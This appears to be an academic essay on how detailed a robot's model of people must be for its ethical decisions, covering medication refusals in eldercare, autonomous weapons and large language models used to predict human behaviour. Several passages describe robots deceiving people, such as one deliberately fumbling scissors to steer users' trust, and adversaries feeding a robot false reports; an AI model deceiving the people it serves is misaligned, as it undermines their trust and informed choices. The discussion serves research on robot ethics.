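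A year later, Ding, Ikeura and colleagues (2014), in *Lift-up motion generation of nursing-care assistant robot based on human muscle force*, added a model of muscles and bones. The program estimates muscle effort in each posture, then searches for a lift that keeps this effort low and touches the body where it is softest. Real subjects' postures came very close to the simulated ones, which confirms the model's prediction of how bodies move, but comfort is still inferred from effort and softness. *Human-Comfort Evaluation for a Patient-Transfer Robot Through a Human–Robot Mechanical Model* links body mechanics to comfort more directly, with a comfort formula based partly on questionnaires. Using the formula to choose the lifting points and posture reduced the burden on the waist by 44.2%.

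These lifting models are probably the best support for the matching claim, because the robot has one job and the model fits it closely. However, a patient can be physically comfortable and still be ashamed that her gown has slipped, or not want to get up at all, and none of the models helps the robot decide whether to lift her.

### A refused tablet

Suppose an 82-year-old woman who lives alone takes a tablet every morning to prevent blood clots. One morning the robot brings it and she says, "Not today." Using a health worker's estimates of benefit and harm, as in Vanderelst and Winfield's medicine-reminder example, the robot can tell how much a missed dose matters, but not why she is refusing.

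In medical ethics, a refusal is usually considered autonomous if the patient means it and understands her condition and what may happen without treatment. She must also be reasonably free of outside pressure and of influences such as pain, irrational fear or the effects of a drug. Patients who refuse in the same words can therefore differ in any of these respects.

| Why she refuses | A reasonable response | What the robot could observe |
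|---|---|---|
| She took the tablet an hour ago | Leave it, because a second dose could harm her | An empty pillbox, though she may not have swallowed the tablet |
| She thinks it is a sleeping pill | Explain what it is for | Her answer, if the robot asks |
| It has been making her dizzy | Stop pressing her and offer to call the doctor | A stumble, but not what caused it |
| She and her doctor agreed last month that she could stop | Accept her refusal | Nothing in the room, only a note in her medical record |
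| She has just had bad news | Ask again in an hour | Her tears, but not the reason for them |
| Her son has told her that the tablets cost too much | Tell the nurse, but not the son | Nothing, unless she mentions it |

In most of these cases, the robot has to talk to her to find out. Bianco and Ognibene point out that when one of the systems they reviewed, by Devin and colleagues, can't observe a fact, it can learn it only by asking the person or seeing her do something that reveals it. If the robot finds last week's tablets in a plant pot, for instance, it can infer that she has been refusing them for longer than she admits.

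How much the robot has to find out depends on the medicine. Suppose that calling the nurse about a refusal she has thought through costs 2 points in lost privacy and trust, while keeping quiet about a refusal based on a misunderstanding costs 8. These figures and the ones that follow are invented. If p is the probability that she has misunderstood, the robot should call when

8p > 2(1 − p)

which means when p is above 20%. If the tablet is only a vitamin and keeping quiet about a misunderstanding costs 0.5, the limit rises to 80%. The robot can then accept almost any refusal and needs hardly any model of her. The robot, the room and the task are the same in both cases, so matching the model to the domain has to mean matching it to what is at stake as well.

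Suppose a woman refuses her tablet against blood clots, and the robot estimates a 30% probability that she doesn't understand her treatment. If it can only call someone or keep quiet, it should call. But it can also ask her what the tablet is for. If 90% of people who understand their treatment can answer correctly, and only 20% of those who don't, a correct answer lowers the probability to 9% and a wrong one raises it to 77%. The robot should therefore accept her refusal if she answers correctly and call if she doesn't.

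Asking also treats her with more respect than calling someone without telling her. Wilson et al. (2020) note that most older adults prefer to be involved in decisions about their health. But she may find a quiz every morning insulting, and a person with dementia may fluently give an answer she learned years ago. The robot needs some idea of which kind of person it is talking to before it can judge how reliable her answer is.

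### Anderson and Anderson's duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have worked on this dilemma since the 2000s. They start from duties in medical ethics, such as avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Each possible action gets a score for every duty, from −2 (seriously violated) to 2 (strongly satisfied). A program then uses cases on which ethicists agree to learn how to choose when the duties conflict.

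From four cases of patients refusing treatment, the program derived a rule that also gave the right answer in the other 14 possible cases. Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would do any harm or sacrifice a great deal of good. The Andersons built the rule into EthEl, a program that reminds older people to take their medicine. A doctor enters when each dose is due, how much harm missing it could do, how much good taking it would do, and how many hours it takes for the harm to occur or the benefit to be lost. EthEl uses this information to update its scores for harm and benefit as the hours pass, and follows the rule to decide when to remind the patient and, eventually, when to message the doctor.

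The rule for health workers depends on whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, so a nurse following it would have to judge the patient's understanding. EthEl needs only a clock and some medical estimates, and nothing the doctor enters into it measures whether the refusal is autonomous.

The Andersons' later robot has more duties but treats a refusal in much the same way. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give it ten perceptions, including "low battery", "persistent immobility" and "refused medication". It uses these to score six actions on seven duties, then selects the best action using a principle based on earlier cases. In their worked example, three of the duties score 0 for every action. The other four are as follows.

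| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready for work | Do good to the patient | Respect her autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind her | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with her | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn her | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify someone | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The principle selects the reminder, the only action that keeps a commitment. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes versions of the system in simulation and on a real robot.

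Unlike the Bristol layer, this robot can choose quickly without simulating anyone, and a reader of the table can see which duties favoured the reminder. But "refused medication" is a single perception that doesn't include reasons, so the robot could not distinguish between the six refusals of the tablet against blood clots. The scores also contain a simple model of the human, in which notifying someone counts twice as heavily against autonomy as warning the patient, whether she is a private person or tells her daughter everything.

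A designer could add perceptions such as "seems confused" or "has explained her reasons", and could add duties if the existing ones weren't enough. The robot would then need a model of the patient to decide whether she is confused. The duty-based approach is therefore simpler than simulation mainly when the ethically important facts are easy to detect.

It also depends on ethicists agreeing about the cases that the program learns from. Anderson argues that they usually will agree in the areas where such machines are likely to work. A Robohub poll with 325 responses asked whether a care robot should obey an alcoholic or an overeater who orders something unhealthy. In both cases, the public's answers depended significantly on who owned the robot, which has nothing to do with the patient's state of mind.

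### Deceiving people for their own good

A robot that helps someone sort pills might encourage them to continue by overstating how well they are doing. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, asked when such deception is acceptable. They compared it with letting a child win at Connect Four, either by playing badly or by allowing the child to cheat. They considered pill-sorting high-risk, because mistakes can be fatal, and the game low-risk.

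In January 2020, 100 adults took a survey through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A month later, 22 of 30 invited ethics experts answered similar questions. The public gave their own opinions, while the experts judged each scenario by five ethical theories and could answer "uncertain".

Chen and colleagues tested whether people judged the two deceptions differently. The older adult and the child were frustrated in both cases. The figures below are p-values, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if people made no distinction between the scenarios. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

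| Basis of the judgement | One mistake each | Half the pills sorted wrongly, or five games lost in a row |
|---|---|---|
| The public's own opinion | 0.055 | below 0.0001 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Ethics of care | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.13 | 0.008 |

Where the difference was significant, deceiving the older adult was less acceptable than deceiving the child. When each had made one mistake, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care, which bases moral judgement on relationships and people's dependence on each other. When both were doing badly, it was significant for the public and under every theory except social justice.

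The expert results come from very few people. This test gives a p-value of 0.031 if six experts judged the two scenarios differently, all in the same direction, and 0.063, the figure for Kantian ethics, if five did. The scenarios also differ in the person's age, the stakes and the kind of deception, so the surveys can't show which of these explains the difference in judgments.

The results suggest that a robot must track how well someone is doing to judge whether a white lie is harmless. It can easily count wrongly sorted pills, but estimating frustration is harder, and the survey cases don't specify whether the person would mind being deceived. One man may be grateful for the encouragement, while another would be furious to learn that the robot had praised him for a dangerous mistake.

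### Learning about one person

These differences are a reason to give the robot a model of the particular person it works for. The robot has to make decisions from its first morning, so it needs a starting model. Bianco and Ognibene describe a neural network by Rabinowitz and colleagues that starts with what it has learned from many others and adjusts to a newcomer after a few observations. In Görür and colleagues' system, the robot learns a partner's preferences while they work together.

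The person will also change. Suppose she takes her tablet on 95 of the first 100 mornings and then starts refusing it every other day. Ten days later, her overall average has fallen only from 95% to 91%, so a robot that relies on the average would barely detect the change. A robot that considers only the last ten days would calculate 50%, but after another ten days it would treat that rate as normal for her. To recognise the change as a possible sign of illness or depression, the robot has to keep the old record and compare it with the new one.

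*Machine Ethics in Care* discusses a much more ambitious personal model, in which a care system acts as its user's "moral avatar" and makes moral decisions as the user would. Such a system could follow the wishes of a woman who has always put her independence before her health. But it would have learned those wishes from her past, and she may want something else now that she is ill. A more accurate model of her earlier wishes wouldn't settle whether the system should follow those or her present ones.

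Some of the changes will be responses to the robot. ATR recorded visitors to the shopping centre with a robot that stayed still and with one that approached everyone who came in, because the robot's movements might affect theirs. At home, this influence can build up over months. If the woman discovers that "I've already taken it" ends the conversation, she may say it every morning. The robot's model would then predict her answers very well, and its record would show that she was taking all her medicine even though she was taking none.

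A robot's character may also affect how much it learns about its user. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) examines ElliQ, a home companion that looks like a desk lamp and has no face, but calls it "she" to reflect its voice and persona. People who think of a machine this way may confide in it as they would in a visitor. That would give the robot a better model of them, but they might also reveal more than they would knowingly put on record.

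### The privacy cost

To tell a considered refusal from a confused one, the robot may need to record the woman's medicines, moods, conversations and visitors for months. If this record leaks, a thief could find out when she is confused and whom she trusts. The shell game showed that a robot with a model of a person's trust could use it to mislead them, and anyone who obtained the woman's record could do the same to her. Even authorised use can harm her, because the robot may be set up to notify the son who thinks the tablets cost too much.

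Designers can keep some information from a robot. ElliQ can keep track of medications and notify a caregiver if its user feels unwell, but Berlinger et al. report that it can't access or manage financial data, even if the user asks. This protects her from one kind of abuse, but it also means the robot couldn't learn from her bank account that she had stopped buying her medicine to save money. The same restriction would be harder to maintain in a general-purpose home robot run by a large model, because its owner might want it to pay the bills.

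Some help needs no personal model. ACCOMPANY's *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms*, from a European project on robots for older people, lists wearable alarms, fall sensors and pillboxes that help people take their medicines on time. A fall sensor can summon help whether a person tripped or fainted. Before adding a more revealing sensor or a longer memory, a designer can ask whether the extra information could change what the robot does. If a user refuses a vitamin tablet, recording it would change almost nothing, so the robot has no good reason to keep a record. But a record of refused tablets against blood clots could reveal a decline that nobody else has noticed, and the user may reasonably decide that this is worth some loss of privacy. She should make that decision while she still understands what the robot will keep and who can see it.

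## Military robots

None of the human models that Vanderelst and Winfield cited in support of the matching claim came from a military robot. Many military robots hardly need a human model, because the person steering them by remote control can look out for bystanders. In *Killing Made Easy*, a chapter critical of armed robots, Noel Sharkey estimated that 6,000 to 12,000 ground robots were at work in Middle Eastern conflict zones, up from 150 in 2004. Most dealt with roadside bombs or searched caves and buildings.

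The matching claim faces its hardest test when the robot itself decides whether to use force. Designers must then decide what the robot needs to know about the people in front of it, and much of the answer comes from the law of armed conflict.

### What the ethical governor checks

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is the best-known design for such a robot. His group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype in simulation, and he summarised its two main conditions in a chapter for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office. An attack must not violate any prohibition from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, and an obligation from a human commander must require it.

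The governor sits between the robot's controller and its motors and weapons. Before the governor applies any rule, the robot's perception system labels each person or object, for instance as a combatant or noncombatant, and gives each label a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold set before the mission, the robot may not attack. Otherwise the governor turns the available information into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark" and compares them with its rules.

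The last check is proportionality, the legal requirement that expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The prototype rated the target's importance from 1 to 5, and the harm it allowed to bystanders ranged from none at 1 to a high level at 5. These values were hypothetical, and Sharkey objects that nobody has a measure for deriving real ones. Whenever the governor blocks an attack, it reports the rule responsible so that the robot or its commander can change the plan.

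Arkin's group demonstrated the governor with a simulated aircraft. In one scene, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries counted as cultural property. In the other, a convoy had stopped near a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor allowed an attack that would spare both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi.

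Neither decision involved predicting what anyone would do. A rule protected the mourners because of where they stood, and it would not have applied if they had been burying their dead in a field. The estimate of harm in the second scene used fixed distances from the point of attack and did not allow for the taxi driving off or for residents running out to help the injured. A Bristol-style layer would have tried to simulate both.

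The governor still depends on a model of the human, but most of that model is implicit in the labels it receives. Its rules sensibly require the robot to treat an enemy who has surrendered or been wounded as a noncombatant and to call friendly forces to take him prisoner, but something other than the governor has to determine that he has surrendered. The design relies on the stated assumption that robots will eventually be able to identify people accurately in the confusion of battle. Briggs noted that other ethical reasoners of the time relied on a similar assumption, that facts such as whether a soldier is surrendering would be supplied in advance.

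### What the law makes a robot find out

The law of armed conflict protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also protects soldiers who are in enemy hands, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are unconscious or too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. These soldiers lose the protection if they do something hostile or try to escape.

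Sensors can't detect any of these facts directly.

| Legal question | What a sensor might detect | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Is this civilian taking a direct part in hostilities? | A man digging beside a road | Whether the hole is for a bomb or a water pipe |
| Is this soldier surrendering? | Raised hands | Whether the gesture expresses an intention to give up |
| Is this soldier too badly wounded to fight? | A man lying still beside a rifle | Whether he could still pick it up |
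| Has this civilian stopped taking part? | A man walking home unarmed | Whether he has finished, or is fetching more ammunition |

Lawyers disagree about some of the answers. A standard example is someone who farms by day and fights by night. He may regain his protection every morning, or he may remain a lawful target until he clearly gives up fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) consulted experts for six years without settling such points, and its 2009 guidance is not binding and gives only the ICRC's view. A robot therefore could not determine the farmer's legal status during the day even from a perfect prediction of what he will do that night.

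The law requires a robot to infer less about a person's mind than the table might suggest. Under the Red Cross guidance, an act is judged by the purpose it objectively serves, not by the private feelings of the person doing it, so a robot does not need to know whether the man by the road hates the army. Similarly, surrender has to be expressed, so the robot must recognise the expression but need not be sure it is sincere. But a person's knowledge can still be decisive. According to the guidance, a driver who does not know there is a bomb in his truck remains protected, although his driving looks exactly like an accomplice's.

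### From missiles to checkpoints

How much of this a robot needs depends on where it works.

| Setting | People the robot may affect | What its human model has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Undersea search | Normally none | Almost nothing, if it keeps out of forbidden areas |
| Intercepting missiles at sea | Normally none in the missile | How to avoid mistaking a crewed aircraft for a missile |
| Fighting between uniformed forces | Soldiers, medics, the wounded, people giving up | Surrender, injury and medical work |
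| Checkpoint or patrol in a town | Anyone | Purposes, knowledge, fear, misunderstanding and deceit |

Arkin describes work at the US Naval Postgraduate School in which an unmanned undersea vehicle checked its plans against ethical constraints and completed a search without entering off-limits areas. The vehicle needed a map to do this, but it did not need a theory of mind.

Missile defence has been automatic for decades. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin cites Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun that can find, evaluate, track and engage a target by itself. Missile defence is the most convincing case for the matching claim. A missile has no beliefs and cannot surrender. Letting it hit the ship could kill many people, while stopping it far from anyone else harms nobody, so the two options' scores differ enough for a very crude model to rank them correctly.

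A ship's defence system can ignore human intentions only while the objects approaching the ship are missiles. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Arkin attributes this partly to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe, and he argues that engineers can build robots without this weakness. The case supports his argument, because the ship's own data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. It also shows how much more the system has to model once an approaching object may have a pilot, including what he intends and why he isn't answering the radio.

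In a town, a military robot constantly needs to reason about people's mental states. Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello argued this in a 2012 chapter on moving military robots from noncivilian to civilian settings, published in the collection *Robot Ethics*. According to a review of the collection, they observed that enemies no longer always face each other in clearly defined uniforms. Where fighters blend in with everyone else, soldiers have to make snap judgements about people by attributing mental states to them based on their behaviour. A robot would have to do this as well as soldiers do. The argument follows from the legal categories and doesn't require Bello and Bringsjord's broader claim that moral judgement itself depends on mindreading.

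Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing down. The driver may be planning an attack. His brakes may also have failed, he may have missed the sign or be unable to read it, or he may be taking his wife to hospital. A constant-speed model forecasts the same path in every case. But his response to a shout, a light or a barrier will differ, and the robot can choose well among these only if its model covers what he knows and wants.

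The worst-case bounds used in factories don't solve this problem for armed robots, because a robot that assumes anyone might attack protects its own side by endangering the people it has misjudged. In a factory, a robot arm that assumes anyone might reach for it only stops more often than necessary.

### Sharkey's objection

Sharkey doubted that a machine could make these distinctions. To instruct a robot not to shoot civilians, a programmer needs a precise definition of a civilian, which the law doesn't supply. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian essentially as anyone who is not a combatant. The robot would also have to detect whatever the definition mentioned. He thought its sensors could establish that something was a human, or at least an animal, "but not much else". He concluded that where fighters wear no uniform, choosing whom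 to attack would depend on awareness of the whole situation and on theory of mind. His examples of people it would be wrong to shoot include children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead.

Part of this argument is out of date. Sharkey wrote that software for recognising faces and expressions did not work well on people moving in real time, but it has improved greatly since. A modern classifier also doesn't need a written definition of a category, because it can learn the category from examples, as people mostly do.

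But the examples need correct labels, which are hard to get in war. Sharkey recounts how the operators of an American drone in Afghanistan mistook a man for Osama bin Laden. They fired a missile that killed three people, later reported to be local men collecting scrap metal. If nobody had investigated, the record could have listed three dead fighters, and a system trained on it would have learned that men who look and move like scrap collectors are targets. Informants can also corrupt the record. During the Vietnam War, South Vietnamese officials put people on an American assassination list to get rid of gambling debts or settle family quarrels.

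His other objection does not depend on technology. Even a robot that had all the laws of war and could distinguish people as well as a human would still have to interpret the rules, as judges do. Arkin lists the same difficulty among the known problems of machine ethics: rules are abstract, their terms mean different things in different contexts, and they often conflict.

### Holding fire

*Robots and Respect*, Robert Sparrow's survey of the ethics of autonomous weapons, presents much of the debate as two rounds of argument between Arkin and his critics. Arkin claims that robots may eventually follow the laws of war as well as soldiers or better, not that a robot would never kill the wrong person. Soldiers get frightened and angry. They also have to protect themselves, so they may shoot at someone they aren't sure about. A robot can hold its fire until the target is certain, even if waiting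 gets it destroyed. In 2017 Arkin thought the technology was probably "a decade or two away" from use in battle.

Sharkey replies that the poor conduct of some soldiers is a reason to train and monitor them better. He adds that soldiers can be held to account for what they do, while switching off a robot punishes nobody. A comparison of robots and soldiers also has to cover the same situations, because a robot that acts only in clear cases could have a better record than soldiers who handle all the doubtful ones.

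Holding fire is a strong reply when only the robot is at risk, but a weaker one when the robot is protecting others. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a robot guards the entrance to a crowded shelter. Out of every 1,000 people who walk up to it, one intends to attack, and an attack that gets through kills 20 people. The robot's model of humans recognises 99% of attackers and mistakes 1% of everyone else for attackers.

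| Policy | Harmless people the robot kills per 1,000 | People attackers kill per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at everyone the model identifies as an attacker | 10 | 0.2 |
| Hold fire unless certain | 0 | 20 |

The model picks out about ten harmless people for each attacker, so anyone it identifies has only a 9% chance of being an attacker, even though the model sounds accurate. A robot that waits for near-certainty will never fire, so it will kill no one itself, but 20 people will die in the shelter.

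An evaluation module that only counted deaths would fire, since 10.2 is less than 20. The law weighs against firing, because the 1977 protocol requires that a person whose status is in doubt be considered a civilian. Arkin's governor would follow the law if its designers set the threshold high enough. That choice is defensible, but the robot would then give the people inside no more protection than if the door were unguarded.

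A better human model reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Even if the model mistook only one harmless person in 1,000 for an attacker, half the people it identified as attackers would still be harmless. Giving the robot options besides shooting or waiting would be more useful. It could shout a warning, shut the door or stand in the way, since it doesn't need to protect itself. Whether any of these works depends on how a frightened person or a determined attacker responds. To predict that, the governor would need a model of how people respond to the robot's actions, which it lacks.

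### People who want the model to be wrong

Designers could try to avoid most of this by limiting what a robot may target. John Canning, a US Navy engineer, proposed that machines should target only other machines and leave people to target people. If this worked, an armed robot would need little more of a human model than a missile interceptor does. Sharkey answers that a robot usually can't hit a weapon without hitting the person using it, and may not recognise a weapon at all. He imagines a little girl killed because she pointed her ice cream at a robot to offer it some. An enemy could also put weapons on the roof of a school or hospital so that the robot attacks it.

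As that last example shows, war differs from the other two fields because a whole organisation has reason to find out what the robot expects and do something else. American special forces joked that Taliban fighters would let an armed ground robot roll past, then tip it over and take its gun. Other drivers, by contrast, mostly want a driverless car to predict them correctly, since they don't want to be hit. Individuals may still deceive a robot, as when an old woman misleads her care robot about a tablet, or when Briggs's operator lied to get a tower knocked down.

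Such opponents make a low average error much weaker evidence that a model is good enough, because they look for the situations in which the error is largest. Each correction can also create a new weakness. If a robot always spares people with raised hands, fighters can raise theirs to get close, although the law forbids attacking under a pretence of surrender. If its designers then make it distrust raised hands, people who really are surrendering will be at greater risk.

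An enemy could also exploit a robot's caution. According to Briggs, Arkin proposed giving the robot a simple form of guilt, a counter that rises whenever the robot learns or is told that it has acted unethically. The higher the count, the more reluctant the robot is to use force. This is an easy way to guard against a fault nobody has diagnosed, but an enemy who could feed the robot false reports of violations could stop it from using force.

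The boundaries of a military domain also move. Sharkey contrasts a munition that can only search a fixed area with a mobile robot, which can travel as far as its fuel or battery lasts. Even a stationary robot's domain can change, such as when refugees start coming down the road. To detect that change, the robot needs a human model detailed enough to recognise them.

### Rules about where robots may fight

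If a robot can't have an adequate model of civilians, governments can try to keep it away from them. The Red Cross recommended this in 2021, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict or explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on the types of target, the duration and area of operation, and use where civilians are present. These rules would in effect restrict autonomous weapons to the settings in the upper rows of the table, where the matching claim is strongest.

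American policy makes a similar but less strict distinction. A 2023 Defense Department directive required senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons. It exempted supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, provided they select equipment rather than people as targets.

States have not agreed to make any such limit binding. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), large arms producers including the United States and Russia had objected, and the compromise leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. For now, each state judges for itself whether a robot's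 model of people is good enough for the place where the robot is sent.

In 2024 the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme that aims to make that judgement measurable, called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). It is meant to produce separate benchmarks for how ethically difficult a proposed use of an autonomous system is and how ready a given system is for a use of that difficulty. This comes close to turning the matching claim into a test, since it would measure both the domain and the robot.

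The benchmark scenarios will need people, and someone has to decide how they behave. The Bristol group's proxy human behaved as the model assumed. For military robots, testers would have to employ people to try to defeat the model, and keep employing them after the robot enters service, because real opponents will keep learning from it.

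## Large learned models as general models of people

A general-purpose robot has no fixed domain for its human model to match, because its owner can give it a new job by describing the job. It runs on a large model trained on text, images and recordings of robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes such a system from Google DeepMind. The system can control an entire humanoid, including a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, and a smaller version can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot from about 200 examples. Chat models with no training in robotics can now operate robots too. Anthropic reports that, on a good run, one can write its own tools to walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze.

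The matching claim implies that such a robot needs a very detailed human model, because it can do many things and might do them anywhere. No designer could write that model as a short list of assumptions. But the text these systems learn from describes people in almost every situation, so the large model that runs the robot may already contain much of what its ethical layer needs.

### Asking a language model what someone will do

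Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested a simple way to use a language model as a model of a person. A program writes a prompt that describes the scene, recent events and one possible robot action, followed by a question about how the person will respond and a list of permitted answers. The language model assigns each answer a probability, as it would to any next word. The program repeats this for every action the robot could take.

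For the woman in the factory hall, the description might state that she is walking towards the left door, that she was last in the hall at eleven, and that builders took up the floor behind that door at noon. The question is whether she will open the door. Suppose the language model assigns "yes" a probability of 85% if the robot stands still and 10% if the robot calls out a warning. The evaluation module can compare these probabilities as it would compare the results of two simulations.

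The description can also cover one person's habits. In a prompt from *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a language model plays a householder who has just noticed that the robot moved the laptop to the sofa. The prompt lists what has happened since 6:30 and what the householder plans to do next, including moving the laptop to the desk at 7:40. It also gives examples of how the same person reacted in similar cases. The language model returns one decision and a one-sentence reason. This gives the robot a rough model of that person without retraining.

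Other designs skip the prediction and ask for a judgement. To build a set of test scenes, *RobotValues* (2026) had a language model mark each possible household action true or false on three criteria, including safety, and answer false when uncertain. This takes one step instead of two, but it merges the simulation module with the evaluation module. If a robot blocks the technician who is on her way to switch off a dangerous machine, the label "unsafe" doesn't show whether the language model wrongly predicted an injury or applied a rule too strictly.

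### The first tests

Zhang and Soh compared two then-current language models with programs built for each task. On 800 simulated household scenes, the larger model agreed 73.3% of the time with the majority of human raters about whether the robot's action was acceptable. The average rater agreed with the majority 73.6% of the time.

The result was 96% for carrying small objects but 52% for mopping, where it matters how close people are. Zhang and Soh picked out 56 scenes in which the robot's vacuuming or mopping clearly invaded someone's space, and asked both language models whether it did. Both were wrong every time. When the larger one was made to reason step by step, it got 15 right. In one failure, which the simplest motion model would have avoided, its reasoning included the distance to the nearest person, 0.53 metres, and the 2-metre area the robot would clean, but its answer was that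 the robot would not intrude.

They also used the larger language model to plan for real people. In their experiment, 65 participants watched videos of a robot passing dirty kitchen utensils and chose each time whether to let the robot pass the utensil or fetch it themselves. The robot always dropped the knife, but nobody told the participants that. One version of the robot used the language model to predict each participant's trust, and deliberately fumbled the scissors if the participant had trusted it twice. Of the 32 people who saw this version, 9 let the robot pass the knife, compared with 21 of the 33 who saw a version that ignored trust.

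The language model wrongly predicted that five people who had fetched the whisk themselves wouldn't trust the robot with the knife either. They explained that the knife's handle was like the spatula's, which the robot had already passed, and the prompt had not mentioned handles. The successful version also misled people about what the robot could do. As in the shell game, a model of trust made deception possible, though here the deception protected people.

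### False beliefs and small changes of wording

The woman in the hall is in danger because she has a false belief, and early language models handled such beliefs unreliably. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the dispute over this ability. Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved about as many newly written false-belief problems as six-year-old children. Ullman took a standard problem, in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person would expect chocolate.

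Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, found the same weakness when GPT-4 stood in for someone watching a robot. It did well on 20 plain descriptions, from which it had to judge, for example, whether an observer could tell where the robot was going. When they added a sentence saying the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer, GPT-4 got at most one of the 20 right. In a comparable test with a blurred video, 75% of human participants chose "can't say".

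Those systems are now several generations old. Current ones match people on many theory-of-mind tests, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes their performance as brittle under simple changes. Researchers have begun to learn how these models do it. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) traced the computation, mainly in a small open model. Some of the model's components track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and they respond in much the same way to an outdated photograph as to an outdated belief.

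A general mechanism of this kind may be enough for the woman at the door. Her picture of the room is out of date, as a photograph taken at eleven o'clock would be, and the robot mostly needs to detect the difference between that picture and the room to predict that she will go in. The mechanism is less likely to help with questions that apply to people but not to photographs, such as whether she will believe the warning. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether other components deal specifically with beliefs.

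### A model trained on human choices

Language models learn about people mostly from what people write. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on what people did in psychology experiments. The training data were written records of some 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. The resulting model predicted the choices of new participants better than models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks.

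Centaur is the closest anyone has come to a general version of the noisily rational model, with the biases learned from data instead of assumed. Critics object mainly that it reproduces behaviour without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes this argument, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes Centaur's status as a theory of cognition. An ethical layer doesn't need a theory if the predictions are right. The problem for an ethical layer is that Centaur's data lack tasks that depend on space and bodily movement. Choosing between two gambles on a screen is very different from choosing whether to step round a robot. A model that closely matches human behaviour also won't necessarily improve a robot's decisions, as the driving and handover experiments showed.

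A language model used as a stand-in for people can also be biased in the robot's favour. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) lists positive bias, sensitivity to the prompt and weak prediction of individuals among the known faults of such models. A care robot that relied on a positively biased model would tend to overestimate how pleased its user is to see it.

### Tests of safety judgement

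Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks, which are unrelated to the American military programme of the same name, test whether large models recognise physical danger. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They generated scenes from robot images and hospital injury reports, then asked models whether an instruction was undesirable. The answer often depends on the robot's job. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a butler robot clearing the table. They also gave the models a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. With the best constitution, agreement with human judges reached 84.3%.

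The second version comes closer to what an ethical layer does. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, wrote 319 scenes and gave each a possible action. In one scene, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and the possible action is for the robot to tell her. The figures are for the leading models of September 2025.

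| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Which injury is most likely? | 92.3% on average |
| Is the danger severe? | 88.7% on average |
| What would the action do to the danger? | 74% for the top models |
| How severe would the danger be afterwards? | 66% for the top models |

The models were better at recognising a danger than at predicting how an action would affect it, and that prediction is the simulation module's whole task. Even the 74% may overstate their ability, because only 41 of the 319 actions made an injury more likely, and those are the actions an ethical layer most needs to veto.

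Jindal and colleagues also showed the models short generated videos and asked them to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for the woman in the hall to walk a metre. Newer systems do better on several safety tests. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that DeepMind's latest reasoning model halts a humanoid when someone comes near and lets it resume once the area is clear. But when the model has to find a key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it is still off by 0.96 seconds on average.

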